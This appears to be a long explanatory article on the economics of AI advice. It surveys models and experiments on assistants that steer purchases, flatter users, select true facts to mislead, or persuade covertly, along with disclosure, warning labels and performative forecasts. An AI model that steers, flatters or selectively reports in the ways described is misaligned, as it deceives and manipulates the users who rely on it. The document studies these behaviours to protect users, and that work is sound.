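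The benchmark doesn't show that language models are honest when honesty puts them at a disadvantage. Its "user" was a statistical procedure fitted to each model's own messages, and with such a user, vagueness only hurts the sender. The hint about ranges raised the models' own losses in 29 of 32 comparisons. The researchers say the study doesn't show what the models would do if vagueness benefited them. They also report that their original analysis misread messages that stated ranges, which gave them a false picture of which models could play the equilibrium. They caught the error by scoring the raw text.

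### When the bias is a wish to please

An assistant can be biased even when it isn't selling anything. In Egorov and Sonin's model, the AI biases its advice towards what the user would like to believe. Users can't recover the lost information by correcting for this bias, and when they overlook the bias, the model predicts polarisation and radicalisation.

Some of their further results are less intuitive. Users who already know more get advice that is more informative and less tilted. Greater sophistication helps a user interpret messages but can make the messages themselves worse, much as in the investment example, where a user who corrects for exaggeration gives the assistant a reason to exaggerate more. Contrary to the usual worry about echo chambers, the distortion matters least when a user's political preferences and prior beliefs coincide. Someone who hopes that a tax cut will raise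 growth and already believes it will would get less distorted advice than someone who hopes so but doubts it, presumably because the first person needs less reassurance.

Auditors often cannot change the facts to see whether an AI's answers follow them, so Egorov and Sonin also propose a test that separately varies a user's stated preferences and stated beliefs. They show that this is enough to infer how responsive the AI is to the facts.

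Real users discount advice when they hear that it is biased. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 people in the United States talked with ChatGPT for three rounds about a misconception they held on economic policy. Participants who had read that the chatbot was biased against their party were harder to persuade. Because the chatbot was arguing against a misconception, discounting its advice made them less likely to correct their beliefs. Users need to know the size of a bias to correct for it, and a warning that an assistant is "biased" doesn't include that information.

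### Commitment

Commitment makes advice more informative in both examples, but fully honest only in the investment example. There, an assistant that could commit would choose full honesty because its average loss is always the user's average loss plus b², which is lowest when the user's loss is zero. In the product example, an assistant that could commit would recommend 3/7 of the bad products. The results differ because the investment assistant does best when the user's action follows the facts but is slightly too high for her, while the sales assistant gains from a sale whatever the facts are.

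*Information Bargaining* divides commitment into three conditions: the sender decides on a policy in advance, tells the receiver truthfully what it is, and then follows it. A trained model meets the first condition until its developer changes it, but users can rarely verify the other two for themselves.

Advertising in ChatGPT is a current example, because users can know about both the possible conflict of interest and OpenAI's promise in the Model Spec not to act on it. Advertising alone does not show that answers depend on who advertises, but the promise can support trust only to the extent that someone outside the company can check whether they do.

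The commitment may hold only some of the time. Suppose that in the product example the message comes from the announced policy with probability ρ, and that otherwise the assistant chooses the message after seeing the product and always says "buy". Even if the announced policy is perfectly honest, the assistant then recommends a share 1 − ρ of the bad products. The user follows the advice only if that share is at most 3/7, so the announced policy must govern at least 4/7 of the messages, or about 57 percent, for the assistant to sell anything. When it governs more than that, a sales-maximising assistant announces a policy just dishonest enough to raise the share of bad products it recommends to 3/7, and the user again gains nothing on average.

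Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego used this set-up in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (2019) and published in *Econometrica* in 2022. A sender first announced a policy, then learned the state and could privately revise the policy. The receiver saw the announced policy and a message, but did not know whether the message came from the announced policy or the revision. The researchers varied ρ and whether senders could lie. In some treatments senders could say anything, while in others they could only prove the state or stay silent.

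Theory predicts that commitment makes messages more informative when senders can lie, but less informative when they can only prove what they know or conceal it. For an example of the second case, suppose the sales assistant can prove that a good product is good. Without commitment it always does so, because the user then buys, and the user can infer from silence that a product is bad. With full commitment it can promise to stay silent about every good product and to admit that 4/7 of the bad ones are bad. A product it stays silent about then has a 50 percent chance of being good, so the user buys it, and her average gain falls from 0.3c to zero.

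Both predictions held qualitatively. Receivers also gave more weight to the announced policy when it was more likely to bind, which suggests that ordinary people can consider whether a policy is enforceable. But the effects differed in size from the predictions. With full commitment, the theory predicts equally informative messages under the two rules, but senders revealed more when they could not lie. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this gap to a group of senders who behaved as though they had no commitment even when they had it. They conclude that making it harder to misreport is useful even where commitment is strong.

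### Evidence the user can check

In the classic argument for verifiable evidence, such evidence makes silence informative. Suppose a seller can prove his product's quality and the buyer decides how much to buy. The seller with the best product proves it, because he sells more that way. Buyers then know that anyone who stays silent has something worse, so the seller with the second-best product proves his quality too, and so on down to the worst. Economists call this *unravelling*, and here it benefits the user.

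The argument assumes that the seller earns more whenever the buyer's opinion improves. As Titova and Zhang (2025) point out in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, this holds when the buyer chooses a quantity but can fail when she only chooses whether to buy. In their model, the sender learns the state and must then make a true statement about it, but may leave things out.

Suppose a product costs 0.6 and its value to the user equals its quality, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Without advice, she expects a value of 0.5 and doesn't buy. With full disclosure, she buys the best 40 percent of products and gains 0.08 on average. Now suppose the assistant proves only that quality is at least 0.2 whenever that is true. The average quality in that range is 0.6, so she is just willing to buy. The assistant sells 80 percent of products, and her average gain is zero. It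 does this without lying or committing to a policy in advance, and commitment would not improve its result.

Titova and Zhang prove that, if the user takes one definite action in each state, such an outcome is an equilibrium when it satisfies obedience and the sender does at least as well in every state as he would by revealing it. The example meets the second condition because products above 0.6 sell either way, so their seller has no reason to separate them from the rest. Titova and Zhang also show that when the receiver has two actions and the states are sufficiently fine-grained, the sender does equally well with evidence or commitment. In the original product example, with only "good" and "bad", evidence does force honesty, because steering would require the assistant to treat some bad products differently from others, which it has no incentive to do.

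Full disclosure is also an equilibrium in the example with many qualities, sustained by the user's scepticism. If she assumes the worst that each vague statement allows, she reads "at least 0.2" as 0.2, and an assistant with a product worth more than 0.6 has to prove it. How much an informed user learns can therefore depend on how she interprets omissions, as well as on what the assistant can prove.

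People seem less sceptical than this. Fréchette and colleagues cite an experiment by Jin and colleagues in which receivers did not draw strong enough conclusions from silence, and senders disclosed less as a result. They also cite field studies of nutrition labels and restaurant hygiene grades where unravelling failed. AI assistants add a further difficulty, because a fluent answer with citations is evidence in the required sense only if the user, or somebody she trusts, can open the source and find that it supports the claim.

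### Reputation in repeated advice

*Information Bargaining* names reputation in repeated dealings as one source of commitment. Suppose the assistant earns a commission on each sale, and the user repeatedly consults it about products like the one in the main example. She follows its advice until she discovers that it has recommended a bad product, and then ignores it for good. Her threat to do so is believable because an assistant she ignores has no reason to be honest, so she has no reason to start listening again.

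Recommending a bad product earns one extra commission now. Honest advice earns 0.3 commissions on average at each later consultation. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium if the assistant expects at least 1/0.3, or about 3.3, further consultations. If the user notices only one bad product in five, the threshold rises to about 17. If today's product also pays ten times the usual commission, the threshold rises to about 167. Reputation should protect users best on frequent, small purchases whose quality soon becomes obvious. It offers little protection on a mortgage or a medical treatment, where the user decides once and may never learn what would have happened otherwise.

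An AI assistant could have an advantage here because many people use the same model and can pool what they learn. A buyer with one bad mortgage might find a thousand similar cases in a public record. But this depends on the model treating users alike. If it adapts its advice to each person, one user's experience is less useful for predicting what another will get.

The kind of record that users check matters too. In the example, any bad recommendation proves dishonesty, because an honest assistant that sees the quality never makes one. If honest assistants also make mistakes, a user has to look for patterns. Calibration is one such check, but a steering assistant can pass it. Real buyers may also react slowly, as they did in Galat and Rizoiu's selling game. (A user may also be unsure whether she faces an honest assistant or a biased one that is building up trust, which raises questions of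 its own.)

### Competition between assistants

A user can also ask several assistants, and whether this helps depends on how their biases relate to one another. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition under which asking several assistants works as well as asking one perfectly aligned assistant. In the paper's model, each assistant commits to a policy for conversations, and the user knows all the policies and makes the best use of them.

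Let u(a, y) be her payoff from action a in state y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be assistant i's payoff. The condition is that there are weights wᵢ, none of them negative and together summing to 1, and a constant k, such that for every action and state

|Σᵢ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + k − u(a, y)| ≤ ε.

In words, some weighted average of the assistants' payoff functions is within ε of her own, apart from a constant. No single assistant's payoff function has to be close to hers. The set of all weighted averages of the assistants' payoff functions is their *convex hull*.

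Their example is a doctor who consults medical assistants sponsored by drug companies. Suppose a patient needs drug A with probability 0.3 and drug B otherwise, and the doctor's payoff is 1 if she prescribes the right drug and 0 if not. Each drug's maker sponsors one assistant, which receives the doctor's payoff plus 3 whenever she prescribes that drug. Each assistant therefore prefers its sponsor's drug even when the patient needs the other one. But the average of the two assistants' payoffs is the doctor's payoff plus 1.5, whichever drug she prescribes, so the biases cancel and the condition holds with ε = 0.

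Suppose A's assistant steers her as in the product example, while B's assistant says nothing, since she would prescribe B by default. She then prescribes A to 60 percent of patients and is right 70 percent of the time, so B's assistant gets a payoff of 0.7 + 3 × 0.4 = 1.9. If it told her everything it knew, she would always be right and would prescribe B to 70 percent of patients. Its payoff would rise to 1 + 3 × 0.7 = 3.1, so it speaks up.

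The general proof works the same way. If the user's expected payoff is more than 2ε below what she would get with perfect advice, the weighted average of the assistants' payoffs is also lower than it would be with perfect advice. At least one assistant would then gain by becoming fully honest, so this cannot be an equilibrium. Collina and colleagues conclude that in every equilibrium the user's expected payoff is within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned assistant would give her. The theorem assumes that such an assistant could lead her to her best action. They prove the same bound without that assumption for a user who compares the policies and then uses only the assistant that serves her best.

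This works only if the assistants respond to each other. Collina and colleagues give an example in which a prosecutor and a defence lawyer each plan as though they were the judge's only adviser. The judge combines what both tell her and gets an average payoff of 5/3, compared with 2 if she knew the facts.

The condition fails when the assistants share a bias. If there is also a cheap generic drug, C, that nobody sponsors, both assistants lose their bonus when the doctor prescribes it. No weighting of their payoffs makes up for this, and neither has a reason to tell her when C is best. The same problem affects the shopper. Competing sellers' assistants may tell her honestly which product is better, but they all gain if she buys something, so they may not tell her when to buy nothing. Assistants that all gain from pleasing her would also share a bias.

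To test how often the condition holds in practice, Collina and colleagues generated 100 variants of a prompt and had a language model score ethical scenarios and films under each. The best weighted average of the variants had 52 percent less error than the best single variant on the ethical scenarios, and 71 percent less on the films. The weights matter, because a simple average did worse than the best single variant on the films. The ethical judgments they tried to match came from a language model standing in for a human, but the film ratings came from people. A third test, which used people's survey answers, also favoured weighted combinations.

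These results show that a good weighted average often exists among models that differ in their prompts. They are much weaker evidence about assistants from companies with commercial interests. The paper also shows that if each assistant's payoffs equal the user's plus independent random errors, a large enough group of assistants will satisfy the condition. But the number needed can be large. With ten actions, ten states and ε = 0.1, the paper's formula gives about 415 assistants for 95 percent confidence. Fewer might be enough, since the formula gives only an upper bound on the number needed. However, the errors of models trained on similar data are unlikely to be independent.

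The researchers also simulated the game in which a user picks one assistant, with at most five or six assistants and a single message. The user's equilibrium payoff was never below the theoretical bound and was usually above it. In most cases, adding a second assistant was enough to improve it significantly.

All of this assumes that the assistants have reached an equilibrium and that the user can work out the best way to question them. Collina and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Hossain and colleagues which proves that, in the worst case, both tasks are computationally hard with several senders: finding the receiver's best response and finding the senders' equilibrium. They also note that commitment may describe AI systems less well as these begin to retain information between sessions and adapt. (Paying forecasters according to their accuracy creates a different kind of competition, which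 depends on the scoring rule.)

### An adviser who expects a second opinion

Many people who consult a personal AI already have another adviser, such as a bank or an employer's planning system, and that adviser may change its advice because of the AI. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an adviser who wants the user's final estimate to equal a target r, which may be the truth. The adviser can predict the personal AI's answer s, because anyone can ask the same tool the same question, but does not know whether the user will consult the AI.

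The user averages her own estimate m, the adviser's number and, if she has it, the AI's. Let w be the weight she gives the adviser relative to her own estimate, t the weight she gives the AI relative to those two together, and p the probability that she consults it. The adviser's best recommendation is

r + (r − m)/w + Δ(r − s), where Δ = (1 + 1/w) × pt / [(1 − p)(1 + t)² + p].

The last term counteracts the AI's estimate. Suppose a project will take 100 days, the user also guesses 100, and the AI says 80. She gives the adviser the same weight as her own guess and the AI as much as both together, so w = t = 1, and she consults the AI half the time. Then Δ is 0.4, and an adviser who knows the truth and wants her to believe it says 108. Her final estimate is 92 if she consults the AI and 104 if she doesn't, compared with 90 and 100 if the adviser honestly says 100. The exaggeration reduces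 the average squared error from 50 to 40, but it misleads users who don't consult the AI.

The adviser exaggerates more when the user is more likely to consult the AI. The exaggeration also increases at first as trust in the AI grows, but an adviser whose number has little influence has little reason to adjust it. If the user always or never consults the AI, the adviser can hit the target exactly.

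The user in this model treats the adviser's number as a noisy estimate and does not ask how the adviser arrived at it, so she is not an informed user. A user who knew the adviser's rule could work back from 108 to 100, but only if she had also seen the AI's answer. Without it, she would not know what the adviser was correcting for.

Liu and Sinchaisri also ran an online forecasting game with 69 participants. People who received advice from both an employer's AI and a personal AI used both, but kept about a third of the weight on their own first guess. A simple rule that offset the personal AI's error reduced the average error of their final forecasts but did not eliminate it. The rule assumed that participants would weight the two AIs equally and ignore their own first guess, but they did not.

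## Users who are unsure how far the assistant can be trusted

A user who doesn't know whether her assistant is honest learns something about both the world and the assistant from each message. Suppose the shopper in the product example thinks it equally likely that her assistant recommends only good products and that it recommends everything. She could hear "buy" in three cases: the assistant is selective and the product is good, the assistant recommends everything and the product is good, or the assistant recommends everything and the product is bad.

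| Assistant | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Good | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 |
| Recommends everything | Good | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 |
| Recommends everything | Bad | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 |

The total probability of hearing "buy" is 0.65. After hearing it, she should raise her probability that the product is good from 30 to 46 percent (0.30/0.65) and lower her probability that the assistant is honest from 50 to 23 percent (0.15/0.65). If she buys the product and it turns out to be good, her probability that the assistant is honest only returns to 50 percent, because the other kind of assistant would have recommended it too.

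How much a user trusts the assistant after hearing its advice depends on what she already believed about the product. After hearing "buy", a user who had thought the product 80 percent likely to be good would think the assistant 44 percent likely to be honest, while a user who had thought the product 10 percent likely to be good would put the assistant's chance of being honest at 9 percent. People who hear the same advice and reason correctly can therefore come to disagree about which sources to trust, because each judges a source partly by whether it agrees with what she already believed.

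### How much to trust an adviser that may say anything

The shopper's calculation requires her to know what a dishonest assistant would do. Dworczak and Smolin remove that requirement. Their user knows only the probability α that the adviser reports its beliefs truthfully, and she chooses the decision rule that maximises

α × (expected payoff if the adviser is truthful) + (1 − α) × (expected payoff under the most damaging messages).

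Dworczak and Smolin use the worst case to represent a user who cannot rule out any message. They do not claim that a misaligned AI would be hostile.

A shopper with no information of her own, who can only buy or not buy, should trust such an assistant completely or not at all. If she follows its advice, she gains 0.3c on average when it is truthful. She loses 0.7c on average when it is as damaging as possible, recommending every bad product and no good ones. Following the advice is therefore worthwhile only if 0.3α > 0.7(1 − α), which means the probability α that the assistant is truthful must be above 70 percent. If she knew that an untruthful assistant would always say "buy", 57 percent would be enough, so knowing how an assistant might mislead her lets her use a less reliable one.

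Partial trust becomes useful when the user also has information of her own. In Dworczak and Smolin's example, a doctor decides whether to order further tests for a patient who is equally likely to be sick or healthy. An AI reads the X-ray and reports a probability of illness, and the doctor forms her own estimate from an interview. Each estimate is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 100 percent, and testing a healthy patient is as bad as failing to test a sick one. The doctor's best rule is to take reports within a certain range, the *trust region*, at face value and to treat any report outside it as if it were at the nearest end of the range.

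| Chance that the AI is truthful | Trust region | Own estimate she needs to order tests if the AI reports 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or less | none | 50% |
| 75% | 36–64% | 36% |
| 90% | 24–76% | 24% |
| 99% | 8–92% | 8% |
| 100% | 0–100% | 1% |

The limit of 64 percent in the second row is the average belief of the advisers who might have sent a higher report. The probability that the adviser is truthful and sends such a report is 0.75 × 0.36 = 0.27, and its average belief is then 82 percent. The most damaging adviser sends a high report whenever it believes the patient is probably healthy. The probability of having this adviser and receiving a high report from it is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, and its average belief is then 25 percent. Weighted by these probabilities, the two beliefs average 64 percent. Reports inside the region are safe to believe because an adviser who wanted to do harm would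 send a more extreme one.

If missing an illness is worse than testing a healthy patient, the trust region moves upwards. The doctor then takes higher reports at face value and is more sceptical of low ones.

With only two possible states, such as sick and healthy, advice is worthless in the worst case unless the adviser is truthful more than half of the time. Dworczak and Smolin show that with N states the threshold can be as low as 1/N. Suppose a machine has one of five equally likely faults and the adviser knows which. An adviser who is truthful 30 percent of the time can spread the false answers evenly over the other four faults, naming each 17.5 percent of the time. The fault the adviser names is then still the most likely one, and a mechanic who acts on the advice is right 30 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent from guessing.

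A cautious user can miss good advice when the adviser is truthful. At α = 90 percent, a doctor whose own estimate is 10 percent ignores a correct report of 99 percent, although the two estimates together would justify testing. A user also needs a value for α to apply the rule, and it is not obvious where she would get one. The model holds α fixed, whereas a user can revise her opinion of the assistant during a long conversation.

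### Learning whether an assistant is sycophantic

Some users become confident of outlandish beliefs over long conversations with chatbots. People call this "AI psychosis" or delusional spiralling. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) ask whether this could happen to someone who reasons perfectly. In their model, a user wants to know which of two hypotheses is true, for example whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. Each round of the conversation has four steps.

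1. The user states an opinion, drawn at random according to her current beliefs. If she thinks vaccines are 70 percent likely to be safe, she says they are safe 70 percent of the time.
2. The assistant privately sees two facts. Each supports the true hypothesis with probability 0.6 and the false one with probability 0.4.
3. The assistant reports one fact. With probability π, the *sycophancy rate*, it chooses the report that best supports the opinion she has just stated. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
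4. The user updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

Once the user in this model leans towards one hypothesis, she states it more often, so the assistant supports it more often. This happens even though the assistant isn't trying to convince her of either hypothesis.

Chandra and colleagues simulated conversations of 100 rounds in which the user starts out 50 percent confident in each hypothesis. They ran 10,000 conversations for each sycophancy rate π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and counted how many led the user, at any point, to become at least 99 percent confident of the false hypothesis. They varied what the user knew and whether the assistant could make facts up. The naive user assumes that the assistant chooses every report impartially. The informed user knows how a sycophantic assistant chooses its reports but not how often the assistant is sycophantic. She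 starts by treating all values of π as equally likely and learns about π and the hypotheses together.

| | Assistant may fabricate facts | Assistant reports only true facts |
|---|---|---|
| Naive user | False certainty above the baseline at every positive rate, reaching half of all conversations at π = 1 | Less common than with fabrication, but rises with π and is above the baseline from 0.1 |
| Informed user | Much less common than for the naive user, but above the baseline from 0.1 to 0.5; declines from 0.6 | Less common than for the naive user, but rises with π and is above the baseline from 0.2 |

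The baseline is the result with an impartial assistant (π = 0). It is slightly above zero because a run of misleading facts can occur by chance. Each report multiplies or divides the naive user's odds by 1.5, so she needs twelve more misleading reports than accurate ones to go from 50 to 99 percent. With an impartial assistant, the chance of this is at most about 1 in 130.

An assistant can mislead the user just by choosing which true facts to tell her. If she states the false opinion, at least one of the two facts supports it 64 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for a fact chosen at random. So a fully sycophantic assistant that never lies can give her more evidence for the false hypothesis than against it, for as long as she keeps stating it.

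Informed users find it harder to detect a sycophantic assistant that states only true facts than one that fabricates. An impartial assistant would contradict a user's false opinion 60 percent of the time. A fully sycophantic assistant that fabricates never contradicts her, and she soon notices. A fully sycophantic assistant limited to true facts still contradicts her 36 percent of the time, because sometimes neither available fact supports her. Chandra and colleagues suggest that this is why the factual assistant caused more false certainty among informed users than the fabricating one did.

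### How often a correct reasoner can be misled

The simulations show that sycophancy can mislead an informed user, but a short calculation limits how often. Let F be the false hypothesis and T the true one, and let O be the user's odds on F, meaning her probability for F divided by her probability for T. A message m changes the odds to O × P(m | F)/P(m | T), where both probabilities take into account the conversation so far and her uncertainty about π. Since T is in fact true, she receives message m with probability P(m | T), and the expected value of her new odds is

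Σ P(m | T) × O × P(m | F)/P(m | T) = O × Σ P(m | F) = O.

Her odds are a *martingale*, meaning that their expected next value always equals their current value. They start at 1, because she gives both hypotheses a probability of 50 percent, so their expected value stays at 1. To be 99 percent confident of F, she needs odds of 99. If she reached those odds in more than 1 in 99 conversations, stopping each conversation at that point would give an expected value above 1, which is impossible. An informed user therefore reaches false certainty in at most 1 in 99 conversations, however long they last and whether or not the assistant fabricates.

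This is an average over the sycophancy rates she considers possible. The risk can be higher at some rates if it is lower at others, which is why the simulated informed user's risk could exceed the baseline at rates between 0.1 and 0.5. In principle, the risk could be about 10 percent across a range of rates to which she gives a tenth of her prior probability, but only if it were almost zero at all other rates. Chandra and colleagues describe some of the remaining effects as small increases above the baseline, but add that small increases matter when hundreds of millions of people use a product.

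The limit also depends on how confident a user must be before she acts. In the product example, she starts with odds of 3/7 that the product is good and buys once the odds reach 1. By the same calculation, she can be persuaded to buy at most 3/7 of the bad products, which is the limit for an assistant that commits to a sales-maximising policy. An assistant can often persuade an informed user to make an ordinary purchase by mistake, but it can rarely make her nearly certain of something false.

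So the large effects in the simulations require a user who is naive or has the wrong model of the assistant. Slight awareness doesn't help much. Suppose a user knows about sycophancy but is certain that the rate is 10 percent. If she leans towards a false belief and the assistant agrees with her, its reply multiplies her odds on that belief by 0.64/0.46, or about 1.39, compared with 1.5 for a naive user. Fourteen such replies in a row take her from 50 to 99 percent confidence, while a naive user needs twelve. The rate she should assume may be much higher. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate of 50 to 70 percent across the leading models of the time.

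Some real cases look more like this than like the ideal user. Chandra and colleagues mention two men who came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but kept spiralling. Real chatbots also do more than select evidence. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that, in its participants' logs, chatbots attributed grand significance to the user in more than a third of their messages and sometimes dismissed counter-evidence. An ideal user would give no weight to praise she expected to receive whatever she said, but a real user might find it hard to ignore.

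### What people infer from an AI's mistakes

People need some assumptions about an assistant to learn from its answers, and they seem to use the ones they hold about other people. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, studied this with 414 problems from an international school mathematics test. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82 percent of them and the average person 67 percent, but the problems people found hard were no harder for ChatGPT. The 911 participants who predicted ChatGPT's answers still expected it to do worse on those problems. As problems got harder for people, their predictions fell about half as steeply as those of participants who predicted another person's answers. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after seeing it fail a problem that was easy for people than after seeing it fail a hard one.

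This can lead people to use an AI for the wrong tasks. In another experiment, participants decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a human or to an AI, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. Humans succeeded on 78 percent of the easy problems and 23 percent of the hard ones, while the AI succeeded on 66 percent of both, so the best plan was to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI. When the AI had a name and a human-like manner, 34 percent of participants ended up choosing it for everything, compared with 15 percent when the researchers presented it as a black box. The share who found the best plan was 55 percent with the human-like AI and 73 percent with the black box, but this difference was barely significant, and the experiment had only 117 participants.

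Dreyfuss and Raux also showed 905 current or expecting parents some useless answers from a real parenting chatbot. Some parents saw answers on the right subject, such as where to install a car seat when the user had asked which brand to buy. Others saw answers about something unrelated. Parents who saw the unrelated answers lost more trust in the chatbot, and 39 percent of them chose a link to it over a link to articles, compared with 49 percent of the other group. The chatbot was highly accurate overall, so many of these parents probably underestimated it.

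These experiments concern competence rather than honesty, and the mathematics results come from an old model. But the same habit could affect how people judge an assistant's honesty. People who flatter us or want to sell us something often reveal it through tone or hesitation, but a user who waits for such signs from an AI may never see them.

### Telling users about a conflict of interest

If users cannot work out an assistant's policy, someone could tell them, but research on human advisers suggests this may not be enough. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had a better view. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were high. When the experimenters disclosed this, the advisers exaggerated more, and the estimators discounted the advice by too little to make up for it. Users of an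 AI assistant could easily discount too little as well, but the increase in exaggeration may not carry over to AI, because adding a warning to a website doesn't change a model's advice unless the developer also changes the model or its instructions.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested disclosure with 2,012 frequent readers of e-books, who each chose a book to receive from a real catalogue. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Most participants shopped through a chatbot running on one of five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

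| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

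The share who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, but the difference was not statistically significant. The reported standard errors are compatible with a range from a reduction of about 12 points to a slight increase. Participants who had been persuaded could then swap their book for a dollar, and could reconsider that decision after the researchers explained the experiment. The explanation reduced the share who kept their book by about 5 points. The reduction was the same among those who had seen the warning from the start, so apparently many of them had not fully taken in the warning.

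It is less clear that following the chatbot was a mistake. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so these books were no worse on average than the others, and participants kept their books about equally often in every group. An informed shopper would ignore the fact that the chatbot praised a sponsored book, but she could still reasonably choose the book because of what she learned about it. The experiment shows that disclosure did little to reduce the chatbot's influence on choices, but it would be stronger evidence of harm if the sponsored books had been worse.

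### Labels and warnings

When a text is labelled as AI-generated, readers learn little about why the AI wrote what it did. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans a message in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as paying college athletes. They recruited participants in July 2024, had GPT-4o write the messages, and corrected factual errors. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it.

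The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. Of the participants who saw a label, 92 percent believed it, but support rose by almost the same amount with the AI label as without a label (a difference of 0.1 points, 95 percent confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0). An informed user might react this way, because the messages were accurate and included evidence, and the label described the AI as an expert without mentioning any motive to mislead.

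A warning about targeting comes closer to describing a policy. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, ran three studies with 666, 432 and 669 participants. Each participant read fifteen political adverts, ten of which matched their openness to new experiences. Five of these ten were preceded by a pop-up warning, which in the later studies said that the advert seemed to be "written in a style tailored to appeal to you". Participants rated the matching adverts as more persuasive, and the warning made no meaningful difference. The studies were large enough to have a good chance of detecting a 5 percent reduction. However, they measured how persuasive people found the adverts, and people may not be good judges of what changes their minds.

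Warnings about sycophancy changed what people thought of a chatbot more clearly than they changed its influence. In Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. Some saw a banner above the chat throughout, which said that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Others saw the same banner with an added sentence about harm to relationships and well-being. Both banners slightly reduced participants' trust in the chatbot and how objective they thought it was. Neither significantly affected how far participants thought they were in the right or their willingness to repair the relationship.

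The second finding is weaker than the title suggests. Before the experiment, the researchers decided to conclude that a banner had no meaningful effect only if they could rule out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. They tested two banners on two outcomes, and only one of the four comparisons met this standard, the effect of the longer banner on willingness to repair the relationship. The other three do not rule out a small benefit. Every participant also talked to the sycophantic chatbot, so the experiment cannot show what share of the chatbot's influence a banner removed.

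*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, September 2026 preprint) provides the main evidence that warnings can work. In two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans, a chatbot tried to change participants' views on political questions, usually by arguing against their initial position. The first experiment used GPT-4.1 and questions about housing, and the second used Grok 4.5 and fifteen different topics. Before the conversation, some participants read a short warning that developers and others can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present one side of an issue.

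The warnings reduced the change in participants' attitudes by 48 percent (95 percent confidence interval 37 to 60), or about 2 points on a 100-point scale. The effect was clear in the first experiment and borderline significant in the second. Some of the change in attitudes may not have come from persuasion, because people who give an extreme answer often give a more moderate one when asked again. If so, the warnings removed more than half of the persuasion. The warnings had no significant effect on participants' trust in generative AI in general.

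In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would argue for. This made no detectable difference, perhaps because they would have found out from its first few replies anyway.

This warning may have worked better than the sycophancy banners because it gave people grounds to reject arguments they already disagreed with. The sycophantic chatbot told its users that they were right, so they had less reason to question it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest another reason, that sycophancy may work by making people feel understood. Their banners left that feeling unchanged. The experiments also differ in their topics, models and measures, so comparing them cannot show which explanation is right.

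General familiarity with AI does not seem to protect users either. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), 407 people discussed a fictional scenario with an assistant that argued against expert recommendations. Those who rated their own AI literacy higher relied on the assistant more but did not trust it more. This is a correlation, and these self-ratings may be inaccurate.

Even a warning that works may not lead people to respond more like an informed user, who discounts an argument only as far as the assistant's policy makes it unreliable. Orchinik and Rand's participants discussed contested questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, so the experiments cannot show whether the warning made them better at rejecting bad arguments or just harder to persuade. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning about political bias made people less likely to accept a correction.

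## Forecasts that change what they predict

Some forecasts change the event they predict because people hear them and act on them, whereas the assistant's advice in the examples so far did not affect whether the product was good. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, imagines an election in which Smith leads Jones by nine votes and ten undecided voters will each decide by tossing a coin. Jones wins only if all ten coins favour him, so Smith's chance of winning is above 99.9 percent. But if a respected analyst announces on television that Jones will win, 18 people who had not planned to vote turn out for Jones, and his chance rises above 99.9 percent. Announcing the prediction therefore makes it almost certainly right, when it would otherwise have been almost certainly wrong.

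Kopec calls a forecast self-fulfilling if announcing it makes the predicted event more likely, and self-frustrating if announcing it makes the event less likely. Machine-learning researchers call both kinds *performative*.

### The response function

Let f(p) be the probability of the event after the assistant announces the probability p. This *response function* includes the effect of everything people do because of the forecast. A public forecast p is accurate if f(p) = p, that is, if p is a *fixed point* of f.

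For example, a user asks how likely she is to miss a deadline, and she works harder the more worried she is. If the assistant forecasts a probability p, her actual probability of missing the deadline is given by her response function, f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p. If the assistant says 60 percent, she works hard and the probability falls to 30 percent. If it anticipates this and says 30 percent, she works less and the probability is 45 percent. If it says 45 percent, the probability is 37.5 percent. The only accurate forecast is 40 percent, because 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

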